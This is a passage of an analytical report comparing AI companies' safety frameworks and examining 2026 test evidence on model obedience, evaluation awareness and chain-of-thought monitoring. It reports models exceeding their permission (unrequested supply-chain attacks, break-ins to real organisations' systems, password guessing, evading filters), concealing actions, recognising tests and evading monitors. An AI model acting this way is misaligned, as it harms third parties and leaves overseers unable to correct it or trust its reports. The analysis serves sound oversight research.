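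Anthropic still describes its policy as voluntary, but such frameworks have become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Companies now write separate documents to comply with those laws. OpenAI (2026) published one in May but wrote that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

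### From a named risk to a release

OpenAI's rules cover a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible on that scale without advanced AI, and either immediate or beyond remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI currently tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, approves the description of each threat.

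A safety framework can set no threshold for a serious risk because nobody can measure it yet, and much of what people mean by loss of control is hard to measure. OpenAI puts resistance to shutdown, deliberate underperformance on tests and sabotage of safeguards under "Research Categories", a second list that has no capability thresholds. A model would therefore not cross a threshold just by resisting shutdown in a test. But if it had already reached a threshold in another area, OpenAI would have to show that its safeguards could withstand any attempt to undermine them.

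The legal documents cover a different set of risks. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it did not fit the framework's five criteria. A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, included risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Anthropic's framework has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns AI that automates research. The fourth applies to misaligned systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. A system reaches it if it could plausibly carry out irreversible sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. This threshold is much closer to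 loss of control than anything on OpenAI's main list, but Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

The next step is to set thresholds, and OpenAI uses two. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing danger, and a "Critical" one creates an unprecedented kind of danger. For self-improvement, a model is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that speed for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example. At that rate, the company could produce three generations in three months before the second test was met, so identifying a Critical model sooner depends on someone recognising that it amounts to a superhuman researcher.

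Anthropic's threshold for automated research also has two alternative tests: whether its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or whether AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation. If the effective computing power behind the best models normally grows by a factor of *g* each year, doubling the speed fits two years' growth into one, a factor of *g*². In Anthropic's example *g* is 9, from a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency, so the threshold would be a factor of 81. OpenAI's figure is five times the normal speed, which would give *g*⁵, or about 59,000, if it lasted a full year. Anthropic's speed test should therefore trigger much earlier, even though the baselines differ. OpenAI compares with 2024, while Anthropic compares with the fastest extended progress it has seen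 without much help from AI.

Anthropic may even be close to the threshold. EconoTimes reported that the pace of new models had doubled, but this doesn't show that the threshold has been reached, because a company can release models twice as often while improving each one half as much. However, the threshold also covers a doubling that Anthropic only expects, and the company has told investors that each Claude model speeds up work on the next. An outsider would need Anthropic's internal measure of capability to work out how near the threshold is.

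Then the company tests the model. OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance the score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. It can add "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. To approximate what a determined attacker could achieve, testers use the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. The rules cover every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and significant agents meant only for internal use.

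A test can still miss a dangerous ability. OpenAI treats any single set of results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models. Anthropic warns that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests. Once AI does most of the company's research, it might also produce much of the evidence about its own safety, which Anthropic recommends that analysts treat as suspect. Some companies do not test for everything. The Future of Life Institute found "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, which included no data on AI research ability.

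Someone then has to judge whether the model has reached the threshold. At OpenAI, staff send the test results to the Safety Advisory Group, which weighs them with other evidence and can ask for a more thorough investigation. A score above the preset mark does not automatically decide the question. At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it uses a model only internally, it has 30 days to publish after determining that the model poses a significantly higher risk, so it can run the model for weeks before outsiders learn about the risk.

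The choice of safeguards depends on the threat. Against malicious users, OpenAI can train a model to refuse, monitor how people use it, or restrict access to people it trusts. Against a misaligned model, it lists five claims that could support a case for safety:

- the model cannot carry out tasks on its own;
- it reliably applies human values;
- it reliably follows instructions;
- human and AI overseers would catch harmful actions;
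- the system gives it no means of causing the harm.

The second and third claims are about alignment, and the last two are about control. OpenAI presents the list as examples, and the list does not require the company to prove control if it has good enough evidence of alignment. A company could therefore follow the framework carefully and still release a model it could not reliably restrain.

OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the revision set stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, approved of the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The framework's text supports this criticism, since OpenAI warns that its examples of safeguards are not a definitive checklist.

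Anthropic separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes that it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. For example, it recommends that once AI can automate research, companies have controls that would stop even their chief executive from getting around the rules on internal use. Its own plan is to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by employees or models. This is a substantial commitment, but although it would detect an abuse by the chief executive, it might not prevent one.

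The final step is deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI's advisory group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate. It tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the scaling officer decide, and they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

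Competition can affect decisions at both companies. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on risks that other developers already create, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report.

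### The five frameworks compared

Google DeepMind's latest update to its Frontier Safety Framework extended it to manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment. Meta's 2025 framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and the company has since added provisions on loss of control. The Future of Life Institute gives both companies credit for these changes.

xAI took a different approach and used benchmark scores. Under its framework of August 2025, xAI could deploy a model that answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. For loss of control it used MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, and required a dishonesty rate below one in two.

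The table's entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI rely mainly on the institute's July 2026 summary. A dash means the summary has no finding on that point for that company.

| Company | Covers loss of control? | Numerical thresholds? | Covers internal deployment? | Who can halt a release? | Audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, as sabotage by misaligned systems and as automated research | For automated research | Yes, for the riskiest internal models | Chief executive and scaling officer; board and trust in some cases | Roughly yearly outside review of procedure |
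| OpenAI | Partly: self-improvement has thresholds, resistance to shutdown has none | For self-improvement | Yes, for significant agents and Critical models | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | Outside testing if OpenAI considers it warranted; no audit of compliance |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as misalignment | Institute asks for measurable ones | Yes | Unclear | Institute asks for an independent one |
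| Meta | Yes | Institute asks for measurable ones | – | – | Institute asks for one |
| xAI | Yes, through a test of honesty | Yes, in the August 2025 version | – | No procedure links a threshold to a release decision | – |

Anthropic's yearly review checks only whether the company followed its main procedures. The policy excludes "substantive outcomes" from the review, so the company could pass if it held every required meeting but reached a poor decision.

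In another kind of outside review, experts with no financial interest in Anthropic assess the substance of a nearly complete Risk Report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their criticisms within 30 days. The company must arrange this only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can also request a review at any time, although the results may stay private.

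### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI applied its safety framework to GPT-6 Astra in less than a month. In early August 2026, internal tests showed large advances in programming and cyber operations. On 6 August the company concluded from these results and expert assessments that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High level.

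A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how good the defences must be, so the advisory group had to use its judgement from the start. The critical commentary on the 2025 revision had said that this threshold "sounds extremely high", but OpenAI had a model that reached it within seventeen months.

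Two rules in OpenAI's framework could have applied on 7 August. If a model has reached the Critical level, or OpenAI forecasts that it will, the company must add safeguards during development. Once a model is Critical, OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text describes controls only for the High standard.

OpenAI's actions fitted the milder rule. It isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and better protected the model weights. It also began to monitor the reasoning of every Astra agent for risky actions, including during training. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

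OpenAI could have treated "cannot rule out" as "has reached" and halted development at once. Its view that test results are a lower bound would support that reading. But a company that had to stop whenever it admitted uncertainty would have a reason not to admit it. OpenAI disclosed its doubts within a day. Under its framework, staff are also meant to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal determination, and they appear to have done so.

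In mid-August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the evidence was preliminary and that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it formally designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, with wider access to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The framework lists both refusals and restricted access as protections against malicious users.

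Only two days passed between designation and release, so OpenAI must have judged the safeguards while still deciding how capable the model was. By then the stricter rule applied, and further development depended on whether OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, its advisory group assesses whether the safeguards are good enough, and its leadership decides. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. According to Axios, it was still planning to rewrite its safety rules in August 2026, when Astra was already close to the threshold or past it.

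OpenAI did restrict Astra, and its framework probably helped it do so quickly because staff already had a definition and a procedure. But an outsider cannot tell from the framework whether the safeguards were sufficient. The published text would have allowed a stricter decision and perhaps a looser one.

### Who should have discretion

The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones and asks OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. This criticism is fair for weapons and cyberattacks. For example, OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons depends on whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help, and Astra's designation depended on similar words. But OpenAI and Anthropic already give figures for self-improvement. Numerical thresholds can also be lax. Under xAI's 2025 rule for loss of control, a model that lied in 49%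 of the test cases would have passed.

Anthropic argues for flexibility on the grounds that the field moves too fast for anyone to specify far in advance which tests will reveal a danger or which safeguards will work. It therefore asks developers to make a strong argument that a system is safe, but leaves open how they do so. Anthropic admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Its long-term solution is to have third parties decide which arguments are adequate.

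Anthropic also gives a reason for not binding itself more tightly. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. In February, Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy, along with its original pause commitment. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could be less safe. This could well be true, though each leading developer can make the same argument about the others. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but changed the policy because it thought the situation was likely to arise.

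The institute also objects that OpenAI's leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group. The framework does give them this power, but removing it would achieve less than it seems to, because the advisory group consists of OpenAI leaders. Anthropic's executives also make the final decision in ordinary cases, and the governance section of its policy includes no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the scaling officer. If the override is a fault at OpenAI, Anthropic's arrangement deserves much the same criticism.

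The institute could not identify a body within Google DeepMind that had the power to halt deployment independently of the executives. The February 2025 version of the company's framework did name bodies, including an AGI Safety Council, that could review and approve the response when a model neared a threshold, so the main problem is a lack of independence. OpenAI and Anthropic state clearly who decides, but those people are also responsible for their company's commercial success.

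Employees provide some check on executives. Anthropic gives its complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, lets staff report violations anonymously, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. These rules would make it hard for executives to overrule their experts secretly, although they could still do so openly.

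The companies justify their discretion over thresholds much better than their control of the final decision. Uncertainty about future models is a good reason to let experts weigh the evidence, as they did with Astra, but it does not explain why executives who gain from a release should make the final decision. One practical defence is that outsiders may lack the knowledge to decide well, and Anthropic points out that no established organisations yet do this kind of review. That justifies some delay in handing over the decision, and Anthropic has at least begun to set up outside review. Under OpenAI's framework, the company decides whether a model needs outside testing.

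### Rules for companies and rules for models

A safety framework sets out what a company's staff should do when a model becomes dangerous, whereas Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published on 14 September 2026, mostly sets rules for how the models behave. The models must not resist shutdown, and they must accept correction and communicate in ways that people can understand, according to the Reuters report in NDTV, *Microsoft Unveils Draft AI Code Emphasising Human Control And Shutdown*. They also may not hide their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*) or pursue unauthorised objectives (EconoTimes).

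Suleyman called the code a constitution of sorts and said Microsoft would use it to train its models after a public consultation. Reuters reported that the consultation would last six weeks, and EconoTimes later reported nine, so the company may have extended it. Anthropic has long had a constitution for Claude, which states that whether Claude can develop sentience or moral status is "deeply uncertain". Microsoft says its AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might have rights. This difference could affect control, because a company that thinks a model's interests may count may have a reason to hesitate before shutting it down.

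People can break a framework by, for example, deciding to release a model without the required safeguards, while a model can break a code of conduct even if everyone at the company has done what they promised. Microsoft's code counts any violation as a failure. This gives engineers a clear standard for judging the model, but the code alone doesn't settle whether executives may release a model that has failed.

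The two kinds of rule can support each other. Under OpenAI's framework, good evidence that a model follows instructions can help justify releasing it. Anthropic plans to check its training data and processes for anything inconsistent with Claude's constitution and to publish noteworthy findings in its Risk Reports. Microsoft could make its code binding on itself by adding one sentence that promises not to deploy any model that has resisted shutdown in testing until engineers have fixed the fault and repeated the test.

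## What the companies' own tests show about obedience and monitoring

Anthropic and OpenAI test whether their models obey restrictions, and the reports they published between July and October 2026 contain plenty of evidence that the models sometimes don't. The evidence comes from simulated tasks, monitoring of the models' work inside the companies, and a few outside testers. To reach a verdict such as "low risk", someone has to judge what this evidence implies about a model that will soon carry out millions of tasks.

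### How a system card reaches its verdict

Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment to be "very low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July. This rating covers the threat of catastrophic sabotage in Anthropic's framework. Lesser disobedience counts only as evidence of that threat, so a model can break some rules and still receive a low risk rating.

The broadest test is an automated behavioural audit, which puts a model through a large set of simulated situations. Anthropic marks a model down if it helps with misuse, refuses reasonable requests, misleads users or does something worrying on its own initiative. Opus 5 scored better than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on various alignment measures, and Anthropic called it the company's most aligned model to date. AI models do much of the grading in such audits, which makes large numbers of tests practical, but a grader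 may share the blind spots of the model it grades.

Other tests measure whether a model could misbehave without being caught. On two of them, SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena, Opus 5 went undetected more often than some recent models but less often than Mythos Preview, a Claude model from the spring.

Anthropic also monitored Opus 5 while employees used it. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs), the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. An intermediate version once lost its login to a service by accident and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic did not think such actions pointed to significant catastrophic risk, because the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. This argument is reasonable for alignment but weaker for control, because a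 model can break restrictions even when it is trying to help its user.

Anthropic's last step was to compare Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5. It found Opus 5 no more capable overall and no more worrying in its alignment, so it kept the verdict it had given Fable 5. That verdict updated an April assessment of Mythos Preview, so if the April assessment was wrong, the July one probably was too.

Judgement plays an even larger role where the tests have become too easy. To assess whether a model could automate AI research, Anthropic used to set tasks that any such model would have to pass, so failing them was evidence that a model could not. Opus 5 exceeded the thresholds for top human performance on all but two of these tasks, and Anthropic wrote that they no longer showed that the model fell short of the company's risk thresholds. Anthropic relied instead on internal measures of its research pace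 and on the experience of its employees, who found that Opus 5 was not close to replacing senior researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, complained that Anthropic was "going on vibes". Employees who work with a model every day have good evidence about its abilities, but outsiders cannot check that evidence, and the employees work for a company that wants to release the model.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had already criticised the argument in Anthropic's February Risk Report that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR had seen some unpublished material, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found significant problems with the report's analytical rigour. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, though the conclusion could still have been correct.

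### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic's assessments of misalignment in its models became less favorable during 2026. In February, it wrote that it did not believe Claude Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals or could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. By April, it had seen Mythos Preview take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. In rare cases, earlier versions of that model had concealed what they did.

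| Date in 2026 | Model or document | Verdict on misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| August | Risk Report on all current models | Low |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |
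| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, changed the risk rating to "low", and the September system cards adopted that rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the same explanation. Opus 5.5 did not worsen the rating, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model says only that the risk "remains" low.

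Anthropic reasons in the Risk Report from a simple formula, which thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through claim by claim. The company divides misalignment into three kinds: misalignment it knows about, severe unknown misalignment that would affect a model's behaviour broadly, and severe unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each kind,

risk = *P* × *H* × *U*,

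where *P* is the probability that the misalignment exists, *H* is the harm to expect if it does, and *U* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The total is the sum over the three kinds. Anthropic then argues in a series of claims that the factors are small: for example, that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and that its monitoring and security would probably limit the damage.

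As thezvi says, the formula is true by definition, but nobody knows how to measure its terms. *P* is especially hard to measure for unknown misalignment, because testers have not seen any. The claims also depend on one another. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that if its models did have strong covert abilities, many of the other claims would fail. Multiplying several small numbers can therefore understate the risk if a single mistake would raise all of them.

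According to thezvi, Anthropic concluded that the claims supported a risk rating of "very low" but chose "low" out of caution. It might have had to choose "low" anyway, because in one of the claims it rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as by someone tampering with training data, as "low", and thezvi points out that the total risk cannot be lower than that.

Caution was justified, because the incidents had exposed a weakness in the evidence. The earliest happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The Opus 5 card came out the next day and stated, no doubt accurately, that monitoring had found no malicious actions or evasion of oversight by that model. But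 the verdict relied on similar confidence in earlier models, and the company was just starting to learn what its checks on them had missed. Anthropic was right to trust a clean monitoring record less after that discovery.

### What a clean result can rule out

Some of the uncertainty is purely statistical. Suppose a model breaks a restriction with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, a tester sets this chance to 5%:

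(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound is about 0.3%, so the tester cannot rule out a failure rate just below that. If customers gave the model a million tasks a day, it could fail almost 3,000 of them.

Anthropic's monitoring figure for Opus 5 is useful because rare behaviours are hard to measure in tests. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 completions has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 ordinary trials. A tester would need about 30,000 trials without seeing it to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. Testers can design tasks that make misbehaviour more likely, but the results then no longer give the failure rate in normal use. Monitoring real work avoids this problem, but it only detects failures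 once the model is already in use.

The bound also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If a monitor catches a share *s* of them, the bound rises to about 3/(*s* × *n*). For 1,000 trials, a monitor that misses half the failures doubles the bound to 0.6%. The bound further assumes that the trials are independent. If a model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, 1,000 runs spread across ten scenarios amount to ten independent trials, and ten trials without a failure give a bound of 26%.

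Anthropic's method combines test results with arguments about what a model could do and what would stop it. The best defence of this method is that no company could run enough trials to rule out a catastrophic act that happens once in a billion tasks.

Failures are easier to interpret because one is enough to show that a behaviour is possible. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, who include researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, describe four kinds of failure by frontier models acting as agents in high-stakes simulations. The models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes, and coached whistleblowers. The researchers presumably chose these case studies because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often models fail.

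### Models that recognise a test

Even a very large sample is misleading if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, measured this effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). In their tests, training against covert behaviour cut the OpenAI o3 model's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

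The models of 2026 also recognise tests, sometimes without writing that they do. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, reports signs of recognition inside the model in about 29% of audit scenarios. If a model recognises a fraction *r* of *n* tests and always behaves well in those, only the others provide information, so the bound becomes 3/((1 − *r*) × *n*). With *r* at 29%, 1,000 clean trials count as 710, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 0.42%.

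That correction is minor only if the unrecognised tests are as revealing as the rest, and they may not be. A scenario in which a model could steal its own weights is more dangerous and more obviously artificial than one about a spreadsheet, so a model could recognise the tests that matter most. Clean results would then be almost no evidence about the worst behaviour, however many trials there were.

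Anthropic tried to measure directly how test recognition and sensitivity to monitoring affect behaviour by suppressing the internal signals associated with them. Mythos Preview then cooperated more with human misuse, but its deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Its rate of misaligned behaviour also stayed below that of two unaltered older Claude models. Recognition had therefore made the results look somewhat better, though apparently not enough to account for the whole improvement over those models. This is better evidence than counting how often a model mentions a test, if the researchers found the right signals.

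Anthropic reported that Opus 5 showed elevated levels of recognizing when it was being tested, though lower than some other recent models. It made the tests more realistic by using real company code and situations from real sessions in which a model would have had a good opportunity to undermine Anthropic. The company thought this recognition was unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions. thezvi objects that recognition matters much more if a model is dangerously misaligned, since such a model has the most to gain from behaving well under observation. This objection is correct, and a finding that recognition made little difference in apparently well-behaved models does not answer it.

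Models also make the opposite mistake of treating real situations as tests. According to the letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, Mythos 5 correctly worked out during a cyber evaluation that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real. It then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". A model that does this might behave worse in real life than in a test where it takes the consequences seriously.

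### Astra and the limits of its permission

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published when the model launched in September, called it the smartest and most aligned model in the world. OpenAI's safety overview made a more modest comparison, reporting that alignment evaluations showed Astra was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

The UK AI Security Institute got a very different result when it tested a pre-release version of Astra in full simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others will install) on targets outside its assignment. The rate for Sol was 6.3%. The Next Web reported the figures in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

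A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. If both models were run the same number of times, producing both percentages would take at least 48 runs per model. With 48 runs each, and assuming the runs were independent, the 95% ranges would be roughly 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, which do not overlap.

The institute counted completed attacks, so the result does not show that Astra is nearly five times as willing as Sol to exceed its permission. Astra is much better at hacking and may have succeeded where Sol tried and failed. It may also have attacked more freely because it realised that the targets were simulated. The public version has the classifiers that the institute turned off, although filters designed to block dangerous requests may do less against a model that attacks without being asked.

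OpenAI's finding can also be true, because a model's average compliance across many kinds of restriction can improve while its compliance with one kind that is dangerous to violate gets worse. Anyone deciding whether to give Astra access to a company's network should give more weight to the institute's result, because a more skilled model can do more harm with each violation, even if it commits fewer of them.

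OpenAI did act on a result of this kind a few weeks later. It had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), cited a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September that the company was shelving the public release. OpenAI's safety framework sets no capability threshold for a model that exceeds its instructions, so its leaders apparently went further than their main thresholds required. This is to the company's credit, and it is the clearest case in this period of a poor result on an obedience test stopping a release. But the decision concerned the public release of a model OpenAI had already trained, whereas Altman's demand at the Security Council a few days earlier had covered training too.

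### Reading a model's reasoning

The companies rely on watching the model at work to catch problems that tests might miss. Many current models write out their reasoning as they work, and people or other software can read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. Monitorability is how well such a reader can tell what the model is doing and why.

OpenAI used to sound fairly confident about monitoring its models' written reasoning. PulseAugur's *OpenAI finds frontier models struggle to hide reasoning from monitors* summarises an OpenAI post entitled "Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good". The company had found that models were poor at deliberately shaping their written reasoning, which made it harder for them to mislead a monitor. But in mid-2025 several of its researchers, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put their names to a paper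 that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

Astra's system card confirmed the warning. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the model "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI measured significantly lower monitorability than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. OpenAI also says in the card that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to try.

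OpenAI found that Astra can evade monitoring, but has not reported that it does so without being asked. A well-aligned model would have no reason to use that ability, but the companies monitor their models because they are unsure whether the models are aligned. A monitor that works only on cooperative models is a poor safeguard against misaligned ones.

In response, OpenAI said it would deploy Astra "with additional chain-of-thought monitoring to rapidly detect and contain potentially misaligned actions", according to Gizmodo. The share of problems a company catches is roughly the share of sessions it monitors multiplied by the share of problems its monitor can detect, so doubling coverage from half of all sessions to all of them would gain nothing if the detection rate fell by half.

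Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass the model's work through the same internal layers repeatedly so that it can do more computing before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that the safety experts it cited feared other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. They were not necessarily alarmed by its effect on Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

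Brockman described the problem in much the same way at the DealBook Summit in November. According to Business Today, he said monitoring may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without showing it. His statement is consistent with OpenAI's own documents and, if anything, mild, because the company had measured a substantial decline two months earlier.

Part of Anthropic's evidence that Claude models lack strong covert abilities is that they are bad at reasoning without writing it down, thezvi explains. A Claude model that reasoned well without writing would weaken the first claim in the Risk Report and several that depend on it. According to thezvi, Anthropic also disclosed that it had exposed the models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot" during training. Researchers try to avoid this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to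 write what graders like, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer.

Anthropic also analyses its models' internal activity directly, which is how it found the unwritten signs of test recognition in Mythos Preview. These methods could eventually replace some of the information that monitors of written reasoning are losing. But internal signals are much harder to read than sentences, and researchers may not know which signals to look for.

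### Which claims about present models hold up

*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model had the best scores yet on the company's behavioural audit, which runs thousands of simulated scenarios, and was "much less likely than recent models" to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed its boundaries. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but admitted that the testing "still has limits". The documents support these claims of improvement over earlier models in Anthropic's own tests, but they don't show that the model is safe in absolute terms. Anthropic seems to have agreed, since it left the risk at "low" despite the record scores.

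Obeying limits is also different from refusing harmful requests. Anthropic reported that, when tested as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards used in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Both customers and criminals could reasonably find it more obedient than its predecessors.

The launch post says that outside evaluators, including METR, tested Opus 5.5 before release. METR (2026) examined only whether the model would greatly speed up AI research and did not assess its alignment, so the evaluation does not independently support the alignment claims. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks. It worked without payment and drafted the summary itself, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

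OpenAI has much less evidence for its claim that Astra is the most aligned model in the world. Its safety overview compares Astra's alignment with that of its own earlier model, and the UK institute's result is evidence against the claim in an important setting. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores of any model, on a test that Anthropic designed. Both companies can claim to have the most aligned model because there is no common test that neither of them controls.

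The same problem affects Amodei's statement to the Security Council that Anthropic believed it had the industry's best record of preventing dangerous behaviour. Anthropic may well have published more about its models' misbehaviour than any rival. thezvi, who often criticises the company, credits it with revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported more cases, in which Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, but the company judged the real-world impact minimal. A company that looks for such cases and publishes them will appear to have a worse record than one that does neither, so counting published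 failures cannot confirm or refute Amodei's claim.

The evidence supports the more limited claim that OpenAI's and Anthropic's current models follow their restrictions most of the time but sometimes break them to finish a task, and that at least one model has become harder to monitor. Both companies deserve credit for publishing most of this evidence themselves. The evidence is consistent with Amodei's view in January that AI systems had already proved hard to control, and with what Brockman said in November. It would not support a claim that current models reliably stay within the limits people set.

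## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents exceeded their permission

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of organisations that had never agreed to take part in a test. The incidents occurred at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the developers sometimes learned of them months afterwards. Agents had acted against their users' intentions before. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 clear cases, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. No agent in these cases took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its records.

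### What OpenAI knew before July

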